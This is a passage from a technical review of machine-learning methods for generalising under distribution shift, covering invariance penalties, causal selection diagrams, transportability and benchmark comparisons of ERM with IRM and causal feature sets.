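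The experimental results were less clear-cut than the theorem. In a simulated problem of the first kind with three environments, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%, while IB-IRM made no errors. With six environments, IB-IRM's error rate was 43%, but ERM with the variance penalty alone had an error rate of only 2%, so adding the invariance penalty made the result much worse. In another simulated problem with three environments, every method was close to guessing. Someone who doesn't know which kind of problem they have could use both penalties, but would then have to tune two weights without test data.

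### Can spurious correlations be removed at all?

The results above concern particular objectives, so a better objective might still solve the problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that apply to every method. It describes the data as a space of d dimensions, k of which are invariant, and examines how hard it is to find those k.

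Finding invariant features may also be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction and as few as two environments. Exhaustive search can find this direction from a moderate amount of data, but it takes exponential time. They prove that no fast algorithm can find it from a similar amount of data, provided that a certain problem of recovering a hidden sparse pattern is hard. This assumption resembles others widely used in computer science, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from them. The result also concerns the worst case. Fast methods can work if, for instance, the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments while those of the invariant features do not.

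The other limit is statistical, and depends on how much the environments differ. Let γ measure how far the spurious features shift between environments. In a linear Gaussian model, and if the shifts cover every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²).

Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the data needed, and no amount of data is enough if the environments don't differ at all. The shifts can cover every spurious direction only if there are at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM, although special structure in the shifts can lower it.

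In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, where a model trained on grey images reached 93% accuracy. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% test accuracy and ERM 69%. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91% and ERM 90%.

They then varied how much the link between colour and label differed across the training environments, and measured accuracy on the group of images where each method did worst. With no difference, IRM reached 61% and ERM 54%. With a large difference, IRM reached 84% and ERM 76%. IRM's lead in the first case cannot come from detecting invariance, because environments with the same link contain no information about which feature is invariant. The penalty may have acted as ordinary regularisation. More varied environments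 raised ERM's accuracy by 22 points and IRM's by 23, so nearly all the improvement came from the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise measuring how much the features' correlations with the label vary between environments before blaming the algorithm. If the correlations vary little, they recommend collecting more varied environments.

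## Using a causal graph to transfer across domains

Invariant prediction, anchor regression and invariance penalties all learn from differences between training environments, so they can go wrong when a new environment differs in some other way. The alternative is to state in advance which mechanisms may change and then work out what follows. This requires outside knowledge, but it can work even with a single training environment. Researchers in this area call the training environments "source domains" and the environment where they want to use the predictor the "target domain".

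### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph with an extra node, S, that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the source and the target domain. Omitting an arrow from S to a variable is a strong assumption, because it means that the variable's mechanism is the same in both domains.

A set of features is invariant if it d-separates S and Y in the graph, meaning that it blocks every path between them. A predictor learned from those features in the source domain is then also right for the target domain.

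Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate the test with skin cancer. Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. In a numerical version,

Y := X₁ + X₂ + N
X₃ := Y + N₃
X₄ := Y + N₄,

where the causes and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target domain, whose population has a different range of skin tones and different exposure to the causes, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each have an extra shift of t. The mechanism of X₄ is the same, so S has arrows to X₁, X₂ and X₃ only.

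The paths S → X₁ → Y and S → X₂ → Y are chains, so an invariant set must contain both causes. The path S → X₃ ← Y has a collider, so the set must leave out X₃. X₄ is optional. The invariant sets are therefore {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}, and the expected squared errors of predictors trained in the source domain bear this out:

| Features used | Source domain | Target, t = 1 | Target, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
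| X₁ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| X₁, X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The larger invariant set is the stable blanket, and its error is half that of the causal predictor. Using all four features is still better if t is below about 1.22, so the best choice again depends on the size of the shift.

The first row shows what can happen without the graph. If two source domains differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction outputs {X₁}. X₁ is a true cause of Y, but a predictor based on it alone has a target error of 2 + t² because X₂ also shifts in the target domain.

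With hidden confounders, there may be no single best invariant set. There can instead be as many as 2^(d/4) invariant sets that cannot be enlarged, where d is the number of features, which comes to 1,024 sets for 40 features.

### Computing a quantity in the target domain

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a more general theory, transportability, starting in 2011. A quantity in the target domain is transportable if the source data and the selection diagram determine it uniquely. One way to determine the quantity is to use an invariant set of features. Another is to combine pieces from several source domains, even if none of them matches the target domain as a whole.

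For example, suppose that exposure X causes disease Y, with no hidden confounder. Hospital A has the same mechanism for Y as the target hospital, and hospital B has the same distribution of X. The joint distribution in the target hospital is then

P*(x, y) = P_B(x) · P_A(y | x).

If 70% of patients in the target hospital, B, are exposed, and the risk of disease in A is 40% with exposure and 10% without, then 31% of B's patients have the disease. The same formula gives the error of any predictor in B, even though nobody has collected data there.

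This calculation fails if a hidden confounder affects both exposure and disease. P_A(y | x) then depends partly on how the confounder is distributed among patients with exposure x, which can change when the mechanism of exposure changes. Many different target distributions may fit the same data and diagram.

### Bounding the error

Even if the target error is not transportable, it may be possible to bound it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the largest target error that is compatible with the source data and the diagram. They search over sets of causal models, with one model for each domain. The source models must reproduce the source data, and the models for any two domains must share every mechanism that the diagram does not allow to differ between them.

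For discrete variables, they can do this without assuming a particular form for the mechanisms. If X and Y are binary and X causes Y, then once the noise is fixed, Y can depend on X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. A distribution over these four functions can replace any noise term, however complicated. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use a neural network for each mechanism and search by gradient ascent.

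In Colored MNIST, the only mechanism that changes is the one that assigns a colour to each label. Let e(y, c) be a classifier's error rate on images with label y and colour c, which the source data reveal. The target error is then

Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P*(c | y) · e(y, c),

and only P*(c | y) is unknown. In the worst target domain, every image has the colour that the classifier handles worst for that label. Jalaldoust and colleagues estimated the worst-case error at about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. Guessing would give 50%.

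The paper also turns the search into a training method, causal robust optimisation (CRO). CRO finds a target domain where the current classifier does badly, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to minimise its largest error across all the domains generated so far. It repeats this until the worst-case error stops rising. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain linked green to one class and the second linked red to the same class, so the next classifier had to rely on shape. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible. The paper notes that comparing this result with those of other methods is not like-for-like, because the other methods had no access to the causal diagram.

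CRO's guarantee requires unlimited data and a search that finds the true maximum. In one simulation, Y had ten binary causes, and a feature Z copied Y 90% of the time and otherwise copied an unstable variable W. CRO learned to predict Y from Z alone, with an estimated worst-case error of 5%, compared with 20% for the causal predictor. But the diagram allows a target domain in which W always differs from Y, where Z would be wrong 10% of the time. Predicting from Z is still better, but the search underestimated its worst-case error, a serious weakness in a method meant to provide guarantees.

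### A few labelled examples from the target domain

Worst-case bounds are meant for cases with no data from the target domain. Often a little is available, such as the recorded outcomes of a few dozen patients at a new hospital. Kostin and colleagues study how much a causal graph helps in this case. They consider linear regression with plenty of source data, n labelled target examples, and a list of M feature sets that may be invariant. For each set, they train one candidate predictor on the source data.

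The list reflects what is known and unknown about the graph. In the skin-cancer example, if nobody knows whether the mechanism of X₄ changes, the list contains {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}. If several graphs are plausible, the list contains the largest invariant sets from each.

One could ignore the candidates and train on the target examples alone. With d features, the excess error over the best linear predictor is then of order d/n. One could also pick the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples, but the general guarantee for this is only that the result is within about √(log M / n) of the best candidate. This can be worse than training on the target examples alone. The algorithm that Kostin and colleagues propose splits the target examples in half and has two steps:

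1. Train a predictor on the first half. Keep the candidates whose predictions differ from this predictor's by a mean square of at most order d/n. If none remain, return the predictor trained on the target examples.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Drop every candidate whose predictions are too far from the average, where the limit is now of order log(M)/n, and repeat with those that remain. If a round drops nobody, return the average; if it would drop everyone, return the candidate closest to the average.

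The first step protects against candidates that are worse than starting afresh. The second can separate candidates that simple selection might confuse.

The result depends on the gaps in target error between the best candidate and the others. If every gap exceeds about log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates that survive the first step and n is the number of target examples, the algorithm matches the best candidate. With eight survivors and 100 target examples, this threshold is about 0.02, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.14 for simple selection.

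This can save a lot of data. Training on the target domain alone takes about d/ε examples to reach an excess error of ε. With a good candidate and large enough gaps, the number needed is roughly proportional to d and does not grow as ε shrinks. The theorem also requires enough source data, a limited shift in the features, and a best candidate whose excess error is small compared with the gaps or with log(M)/n.

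No algorithm can do much better. For two candidates, the threshold is a constant divided by n, and Kostin and colleagues proved that when the gap is below it, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the better candidate on the list. For any algorithm, there are problems in which its excess error is at least an eighth of the gap with some fixed probability, even with unlimited source data. This is because a gap of Δ corresponds to predictions that differ by about √Δ, while the noise in an average of n outcomes is about 1/√n. When the gap is this small, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error, since it adds only the gap. It is not known whether longer lists require the factor log M.

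Large shifts make non-invariant candidates easier to reject. In linear models where the shifts add to the variables, the extra error of such a candidate grows with t², so a few examples are enough when the shift is large. But the gap between the two invariant sets in the skin-cancer example stays at 0.5 however large the shift is.

Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with four or eight labelled target examples and three lists of feature sets. The shortest list had only the stable blanket and the full set of features, the next had the eight sets that are invariant across two source domains, and the longest had all 16 subsets, which requires no causal knowledge. For small shifts, all three lists led to nearly the same error, because the algorithm used all the features. For large shifts, all three converged to the error of the stable blanket. The shorter lists did better only for medium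 shifts, mainly with four target examples. Causal knowledge was therefore useful in a fairly narrow range of shifts, although the full list of subsets would be much longer with more features.

A complete graph does not always shorten the list either. A non-invariant set can be the best one for a particular target domain. In this example, the full set is best when the shift is small. In one construction, all but one of the features cause Y, and only the remaining feature's mechanism can change. Even so, a list must contain more than half of all subsets to guarantee that it includes the best one for every possible target domain.

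### Tests on real data

The clearest test of the algorithm used the light tunnel, whose causal graph is known from its physics. Kostin and colleagues took 10,000 measurements from each of three source domains and gave the algorithm a list of the feature sets that passed an invariance test across those domains. In a target domain with a strong shift, the predictor trained on the source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new algorithm had a low error with only a few target examples, and it did better than simple selection as the number of examples grew.

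They also predicted the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from images, using features from a pretrained network. The 21 candidates came from training with each of ERM, IRM and group DRO on every combination of three source domains. When trained on all three sources, the methods gave very similar predictors, all with high error in the target domain. Simple selection did worse than training on the target examples alone, but the new algorithm did not.

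A third experiment predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set, probably because many genes were unmeasured, so the researchers put all 512 subsets on the list. The experiment therefore tested the algorithm but not the value of causal knowledge. In all three experiments, they set the algorithm's two constants by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

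### Transplanting representations

A graph over named features is of little use for images or text. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, start from a much simpler graph, in which a hidden variable U influences both the input X and the label Y, and X also influences Y. The mechanism of Y is the same in every domain, but the relation between U and X can change. By the rules of probability,

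P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).

They call the first factor abduction, because it infers the hidden variable from the input, and the second deduction. Only the abduction factor changes between domains.

Their running example is a panel of people who answer moral questions, where U is a person's values. Suppose 75% of the panel is type A and the rest is type B, and 80% of type A and 20% of type B say yes to a certain question. Overall, 65% say yes. In a panel with 25% type A, 35% would say yes. But the first panel's 65% could also come from an even split between two types who say yes 100% and 30% of the time, which would imply different answers in a new panel. The source data determine the overall rate but not the share of each type or how often each type says yes, so they limit the possible target domains without determining a single one.

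To search these possibilities, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use the vector w that a pretrained network computes from an input. They assume that one matrix, D, extracts the information needed for deduction in every domain, and that another extracts the information needed for abduction, A_s in the source domain and A_t in the target domain. A transplant replaces w with

w′ = w + L(A_sᵀw − A_tᵀw),

where L is a matrix such that A_tᵀL is the identity and DᵀL = 0. Multiplying out gives A_tᵀw′ = A_sᵀw and Dᵀw′ = Dᵀw. Both factors therefore have the same values for w′ in the target domain as for w in the source domain, and so does the prediction. Trying different matrices that fit the source data generates different possible target domains, and CRO then trains a classifier to minimise the largest error across them.

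The method had 76% accuracy in the hardest environment of Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses. Fourteen other methods, including ERM and IRM, had about 10%. All of them chose their settings without data from that environment. On two collections of ordinary pictures, the results were closer:

| Test | Transplants with CRO | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 76.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
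| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 84.6% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| OfficeHome (65 kinds of object in four styles) | 69.3% | 66.5% | 68.7% |

The figures for the other methods come from an earlier benchmark study, not from new runs alongside CRO. Colored MNIST also matches the method's assumptions by design. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suspect that in PACS the drawing style changes the relation between picture and label, which the method assumes is fixed.

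Another assumption is that every transplanted vector corresponds to an input that can occur in the target domain. This cannot be checked in advance because nobody has seen inputs from that domain. If the assumption holds only approximately, the best achievable worst-case error rises at most in proportion to the mismatch, provided that the classifier's predictions change smoothly and are never completely certain.

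### Where the graph comes from

In medicine, much of the knowledge needed to draw a selection diagram comes from the people who treat patients and record the data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design process with four stages: define the prediction task, draw a causal graph with nodes for the expected shifts, check what is feasible, and choose a method. In its fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The engineers reweight the training data to match the new patients, but this doesn't help because the hospital uses different monitors. They need to calibrate the measurements instead.

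A more detailed example involves photographs of skin lesions. The disease affects the skin's appearance, which affects the image. Doctors also draw marks around suspicious areas, in ways that vary between hospitals. A model can learn to use the marks as evidence of cancer and then fail where doctors mark lesions differently. A developer who knows this graph could remove the marks from the training images, or train on several hospitals and penalise features that depend on the hospital. Butler and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not measure how much the graph improves the result.

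Butler and colleagues' catalogue of medical shifts also includes changes that no choice of features can handle. For example, a new definition of sepsis changed which patients counted as having the condition. In a selection diagram, this is an arrow from S directly to Y, which no set of features can block. They also warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in staff habits or institutional policy may be hard to represent in a graph.

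Adding an unnecessary arrow to the graph and omitting a real one have different consequences. In the skin-cancer example, an unnecessary arrow from S to X₄ would lead a cautious developer to use only the two causes, raising the error from 0.5 to 1. If the graph omits the arrow and X₄ does shift by t, the error of the supposedly safe predictor is 0.5 + t²/4, which grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

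Under faithfulness, the conditional independences in the source data narrow the causal graph down to a set of candidates, and data from several domains can narrow that set further. But placing the arrows from S requires knowledge of the target domain or data collected there.

A few labelled target examples make it less important to get the graph right. If a wrong graph produces only bad candidates, the first step of the algorithm by Kostin and colleagues rejects them all once there are enough examples and returns the predictor trained on the target domain. The main drawback is that this predictor has learned from only half of the target examples.

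## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

Many successes have come from simulations, Colored MNIST or laboratory devices, where the data largely matched the method's assumptions. On more realistic data, large comparisons have found that ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) does about as well as methods designed to find invariant predictors. On tabular data about people, models that used every available feature did at least as well as models restricted to causes of the target, and usually better. Researchers disagree about how to explain these results.

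### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains and predicting in a new one. Their inventors had tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings, so the published results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, under identical conditions on a test suite called DomainBed.

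The suite had seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits were artificial. The other five had more natural domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object. In each experiment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

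They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. These are the average accuracies over the seven data sets:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their version of ERM also beat the best published result on all four data sets where they made that comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and accept that other methods might gain from the same changes.

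The gap between ERM and IRM varies widely by data set. Most of ERM's one-point lead in the first row comes from DomainNet, where it scored 41.2% and IRM scored 35.7%. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six data sets, ERM averaged about 71% and IRM about 69%. The DomainBed results therefore show no benefit from IRM on natural images and little evidence of serious harm.

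The method used to choose an algorithm's settings can defeat the algorithm's purpose. In Colored MNIST, a network that ignores colour is less accurate in the training domains than one that uses it, so choosing settings by accuracy in those domains rejects the models that would do best when the colours reverse. Choosing by accuracy in the test domain avoids this, but requires labels that nobody would have in a real application. Leaving out one training domain at a time for validation is also a problem, because Colored MNIST has only three domains. After one is set aside for testing and another for validation, only one remains for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

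Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a method for choosing its settings is incomplete. This is a reasonable standard for users, who have to choose settings somehow. It also means that DomainBed tests each algorithm together with a selection rule, so a poor result may be caused by the rule.

They also had doubts about their data sets, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would probably collect a few labelled cartoons instead of relying on photographs. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) later made a more basic criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that most of the field's benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that methods like IRM are supposed to handle.

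### Sixteen tasks with named features

Image benchmarks can test algorithms but not the simpler claim that causes of the target make better features, because pixels are not causes of the label in any useful sense. Tables with named columns allow a direct test of that claim. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested it on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts between domains.

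They consulted published research and, for some hospital data, a doctor, and sorted the features of each task into overlapping groups:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that may influence the target but could also be influenced by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
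- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

One task was to predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year, with New England as the test domain and eight other US regions for training. Of the 23 features, only age, sex, race and place of birth were classified as causal. Education was arguably causal, since it raises income but also costs money, so income can affect it too. Medicaid coverage was anticausal because low income qualifies people for it.

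In another task, models were trained on white respondents to predict a diabetes diagnosis, then tested on respondents of other races. Four of the 25 features were causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Weight, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can lead people to change them. High blood pressure and heart disease were among the six anticausal features.

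For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had at least two large enough training domains. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

On all 16 tasks, the best models using all features were at least as accurate, within error bars, as the best models using only causal features, both inside and outside the training domains. The same was true of the best models using arguably causal features. On seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common class. The conclusions were the same for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

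Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training domains to the test domain when models used all features than when they used only causal ones. The drop was smaller with causal features on only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted that everyone would survive.

The anticausal features are a harder test of the theory because it gives the most reason to distrust them. Five tasks had such features. In the training domains, models using only these features were no more accurate than always predicting the most common class, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the test domain on all five tasks.

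### Figures for IRM, V-REx and the feature groups

IRM searches for a representation with the same best classifier in every environment, and V-REx searches for a predictor with equal errors across environments. Nastl and Hardt tested both, along with three related methods, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five methods did better on any of these tasks than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

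Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, later tuned three methods on five of the same tasks. On the income task and on one that predicts which households receive food stamps, the accuracies were:

| Method | Income, training regions | Income, New England | Food stamps, training regions | Food stamps, test region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 82.9% | 81.5% | 84.7% | 82.0% |
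| Group DRO | 82.7% | 80.2% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| IRM | 67.9% | 60.2% | 80.9% | 78.0% |

IRM seems to have failed to train properly. Its accuracy fell by 7.71 points on income and 2.90 on food stamps, the same drops that Nastl and Hardt report for always predicting the most common class, and was identical across five runs. IRM had probably learned to ignore the features, which can satisfy an invariance constraint. These results show that IRM is hard to use, but they are weak evidence about whether an invariant predictor would have done well.

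Reddy and colleagues also compared the feature groups. They averaged accuracy in the test domains over several tasks, using random settings instead of tuned ones:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
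| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The large differences are between the causal features and the other two groups. Results with the arguably causal features and with all features differ by at most two points, and three of the five methods did slightly better with only the arguably causal ones. This is strong evidence against using only features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against leaving out features that are probably not causes.

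Some tasks also provide stronger evidence than others. On the income task, accuracy in New England ranged from about 60% for always predicting the most common class to about 80% for the best models. On the diabetes task, all of Nastl and Hardt's main results for the test domain, including that trivial prediction, were within little more than one percentage point of each other, so the task can hardly distinguish good features from bad ones.

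### Were the shifts too mild?

Nastl and Hardt point out that these results don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems allow for arbitrarily large shifts. In the two-feature example, the causal predictor was better only when the laboratory instrument's offset exceeded about 1.41. The differences between American regions may be too small to give causal predictors a similar advantage.

Nastl and Hardt's simulations support this. They generated data from a graph with a cause, an effect, a merely correlated feature and several confounders, then shifted one part of the system at a time by up to ten units. Causal features gave the best accuracy only when they shifted the effect alone, and by a large amount.

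However, mild shifts do not obviously explain the drops in accuracy. A change in the instrument never affected the causal predictor's error, but on the real tasks the causal models usually lost at least as much accuracy as the models with all features.

A drop in accuracy is a poor test of invariance in classification. Suppose 10% of unexposed people and 40% of exposed people have a disease at every hospital. Neither risk exceeds 50%, so the most accurate prediction from exposure is that everyone is healthy. This prediction is right for 81% of patients at a hospital where 30% are exposed, but for only 69% at a hospital where 70% are exposed. Accuracy falls by 12 points even though the mechanism is the same and no better prediction from exposure exists. Much of the drop on the 16 tasks could have the same cause, since even the trivial prediction lost accuracy on all but one.

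Causal features have no advantage under covariate shift, however large, because the best predictor from all the features stays the same. Nastl and Hardt suggest that something like this may be common in tabular data, where standard models often come close to the best possible predictor.

### Missing or misclassified causes

In theory, invariance holds for the complete set of causal parents, but the causal groups were probably far from complete. For the two tasks based on intensive-care records, Nastl and Hardt classified five of 7,491 features as causal. If a missing cause shifts between domains, the target's distribution given the remaining causes can shift too.

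To test how much their sorting mattered, they removed features from the causal group one at a time. This never produced a model that beat the one using all features, except on one task. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks, and a subset did significantly better than the full set only on that same task. A few sorting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result. A better subset could still exist, because the 23 features of the income task alone have about 8 million subsets. Regrouping the recorded features also cannot make up for causes missing from the data.

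The exception was ASSISTments, a task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. All the subsets that beat the full set left out the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. This was the only clear gain from dropping a feature, and it was unexpected. The skill is clearly a cause of whether the pupil succeeds, so leaving it out should make predictions worse. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools, so the model may have learned unreliable rules for skills it rarely saw.

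Algorithms did not find better causal features than people. Nastl and Hardt could apply invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for features common to all invariant sets, to six tasks. It rejected the model on four and found no causes on a fifth. On the sixth, predicting unemployment, it chose a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week. The second feature is a consequence of unemployment. The rejections may mean that no set of recorded features was invariant, which could happen if causes were missing from the data, or that the data violated some other assumption of the test.

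### When leaving out features helps

Using fewer features can help even without distribution shift, because a model has to learn from limited data which ones to ignore. In theory, the ideal set is the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that carries all the available information about the target. Under standard assumptions, it consists of the target's direct causes and effects, plus the other direct causes of those effects.

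Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured the benefit of giving a model only the features in the true Markov boundary, using 3,450 simulated regression tasks. Each task had 1,000 examples and between 40 and 1,000 features, and the training and test data had the same distribution. The typical size of the errors fell by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 24% for an ordinary neural network and 12% for TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of simulated tables. It fell by only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for the lasso, which already ignore many features.

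Linear regression shows where the benefit comes from. With p features, n examples and noise of variance σ², and if the p features include the whole boundary, estimating the coefficients adds an expected squared error of

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

With 1,000 examples, this is 0.25σ² for 200 features but only 0.02σ² for a boundary of 20 features. With 23 features and a million people, roughly the scale of the income task, it is about 0.00002σ². Dropping features there could reduce it very little, so almost no gain would offset any information lost.

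In practice, the boundary has to be estimated, and the benefit mostly disappeared when it was. With 200 features, one standard algorithm, Grow-Shrink, found 75% of the boundary on average, and 57% of the features it selected belonged there. Another, HITON-MB, found only 49% of the boundary, but 82% of the features it selected belonged there. TabPFN predicted better with Grow-Shrink's selection than with all the features on 37% of tasks, and with HITON-MB's selection on only 1%. For ridge regression, the figures were 99% and 58%. A third algorithm rarely finished within the computing limit even with 80 features, while the benefit was largest with several hundred.

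Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an unnecessary feature adds an error that shrinks as the data grow, while leaving out a needed feature removes information that more data can't restore. When they added or removed features by hand, a missing feature did more harm than an unnecessary one for every model they tried.

The tasks contained no distribution shift, so they don't test whether causal features are robust to it. But they help explain why a conservative list of causes starts at a disadvantage. Such a list leaves out the target's effects and any doubtful causes, and on a large data set, using fewer features barely reduces estimation error.

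### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues propose that hidden confounders explain both why ordinary training is competitive and why non-causal features help. If a confounder's distribution differs between domains, a predictor based on the observed causes is generally no longer invariant. A non-causal feature may still help because it contains information about the confounder.

A small example shows how this works. Let U be poverty, which nobody has measured, X exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a disease, and W a record of housing quality, which reflects poverty but does not affect the disease:

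X := U + N_X
Y := X + U + N_Y
W := U + N_W

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. U is also Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean m is 0 in training but may differ at a new hospital. The best predictor from X alone is 1.5·X, and its expected squared error at the new hospital is 1.5 + m²/4. With k separate records like W, the error of the best training predictor becomes

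1 + 1/(k + 2) + m²/(k + 2)².

| Features | Error at m = 0 | Error at m = 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.50 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| X and one record of housing | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| X and ten such records | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.06 |

The non-causal features reduce both the error and its increase under the shift. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern, which mild shifts alone do not readily produce. Some of the non-causal features that helped on their tasks also look like indirect measures of hidden variables. These include year and marital status for predicting income, state of residence for predicting high blood pressure, and hospital for predicting sepsis.

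The benefit depends on the housing records staying reliable. If the new hospital recorded housing differently, so that W moved by s for reasons unrelated to poverty, the error with one record would be 1.33 + (m − s)²/9. With m = 3 and s = −6, the error would be 10.33, much worse than using X alone. So this explanation does not imply that every non-causal feature is safe to use.

Reddy and colleagues also argue for learning a separate relationship in each environment. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that Y falls as X rises. Giving the model the average and spread of X in each environment corrects the direction. In the pollution example, m can be calculated from the average exposure at the new hospital, so unlabelled records would be enough to bring the error when predicting from X alone back to 1.5, if only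 poverty had shifted.

Their general theorem goes too far, however. Let I(X; Y) be the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and let E be the environment. It is always true that

I(X; Y) = I(X; Y | E) + I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y).

The last two terms do not always cancel when a hidden confounder U influences X and Y and one of them causes the other, although Reddy and colleagues claim that they do. If they did, all the useful information would lie within environments. Suppose that U is 0 throughout one hospital and 1 throughout another of equal size, that X copies U, and that Y is 1 if X and U are both 1 and 0 otherwise. In the pooled data, X determines Y and so provides one bit of information about it. Within each hospital, Y never varies, so X provides no information about it, and the terms do not cancel. The proof relies on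 the false assumption that learning the value of a common effect always strengthens the dependence between variables upstream of it.

Their evidence that real data contain such confounding is also weak. They estimated how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known. Seven of their eight estimates were between 1.88 and 2.13, although the maximum for a target with two classes is one bit. They also asked a language model to list possible hidden confounders for several data sets, which yields plausible candidates but no measurements. Hidden confounding is very likely in data like these, but it is unknown how much of the benchmark result it explains.

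### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Another possibility is that the benchmarks rarely contain the problem that causal methods are supposed to solve. The main evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models' accuracy on a shifted test set often rises roughly linearly with their accuracy on the training distribution.

This would be surprising if spurious correlations did much harm, because relying on them more should raise accuracy in training and lower it in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. They then audited leading data sets for OOD generalisation and found that most still show the pattern. They conclude that these data sets are misspecified, meaning they don't test robustness to spurious correlations,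 although researchers use them to do so.

A benchmark can contain spurious features that shift, yet models that use them can still score higher than models that don't. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy on average in training, and shape with 75%. If colour were still 80% accurate in the test domain, its correlation with the label would have weakened, but a model based on colour would still beat one based on shape in both training and test. The colour model would do worse in the test domain only if colour's accuracy there fell below 75%.

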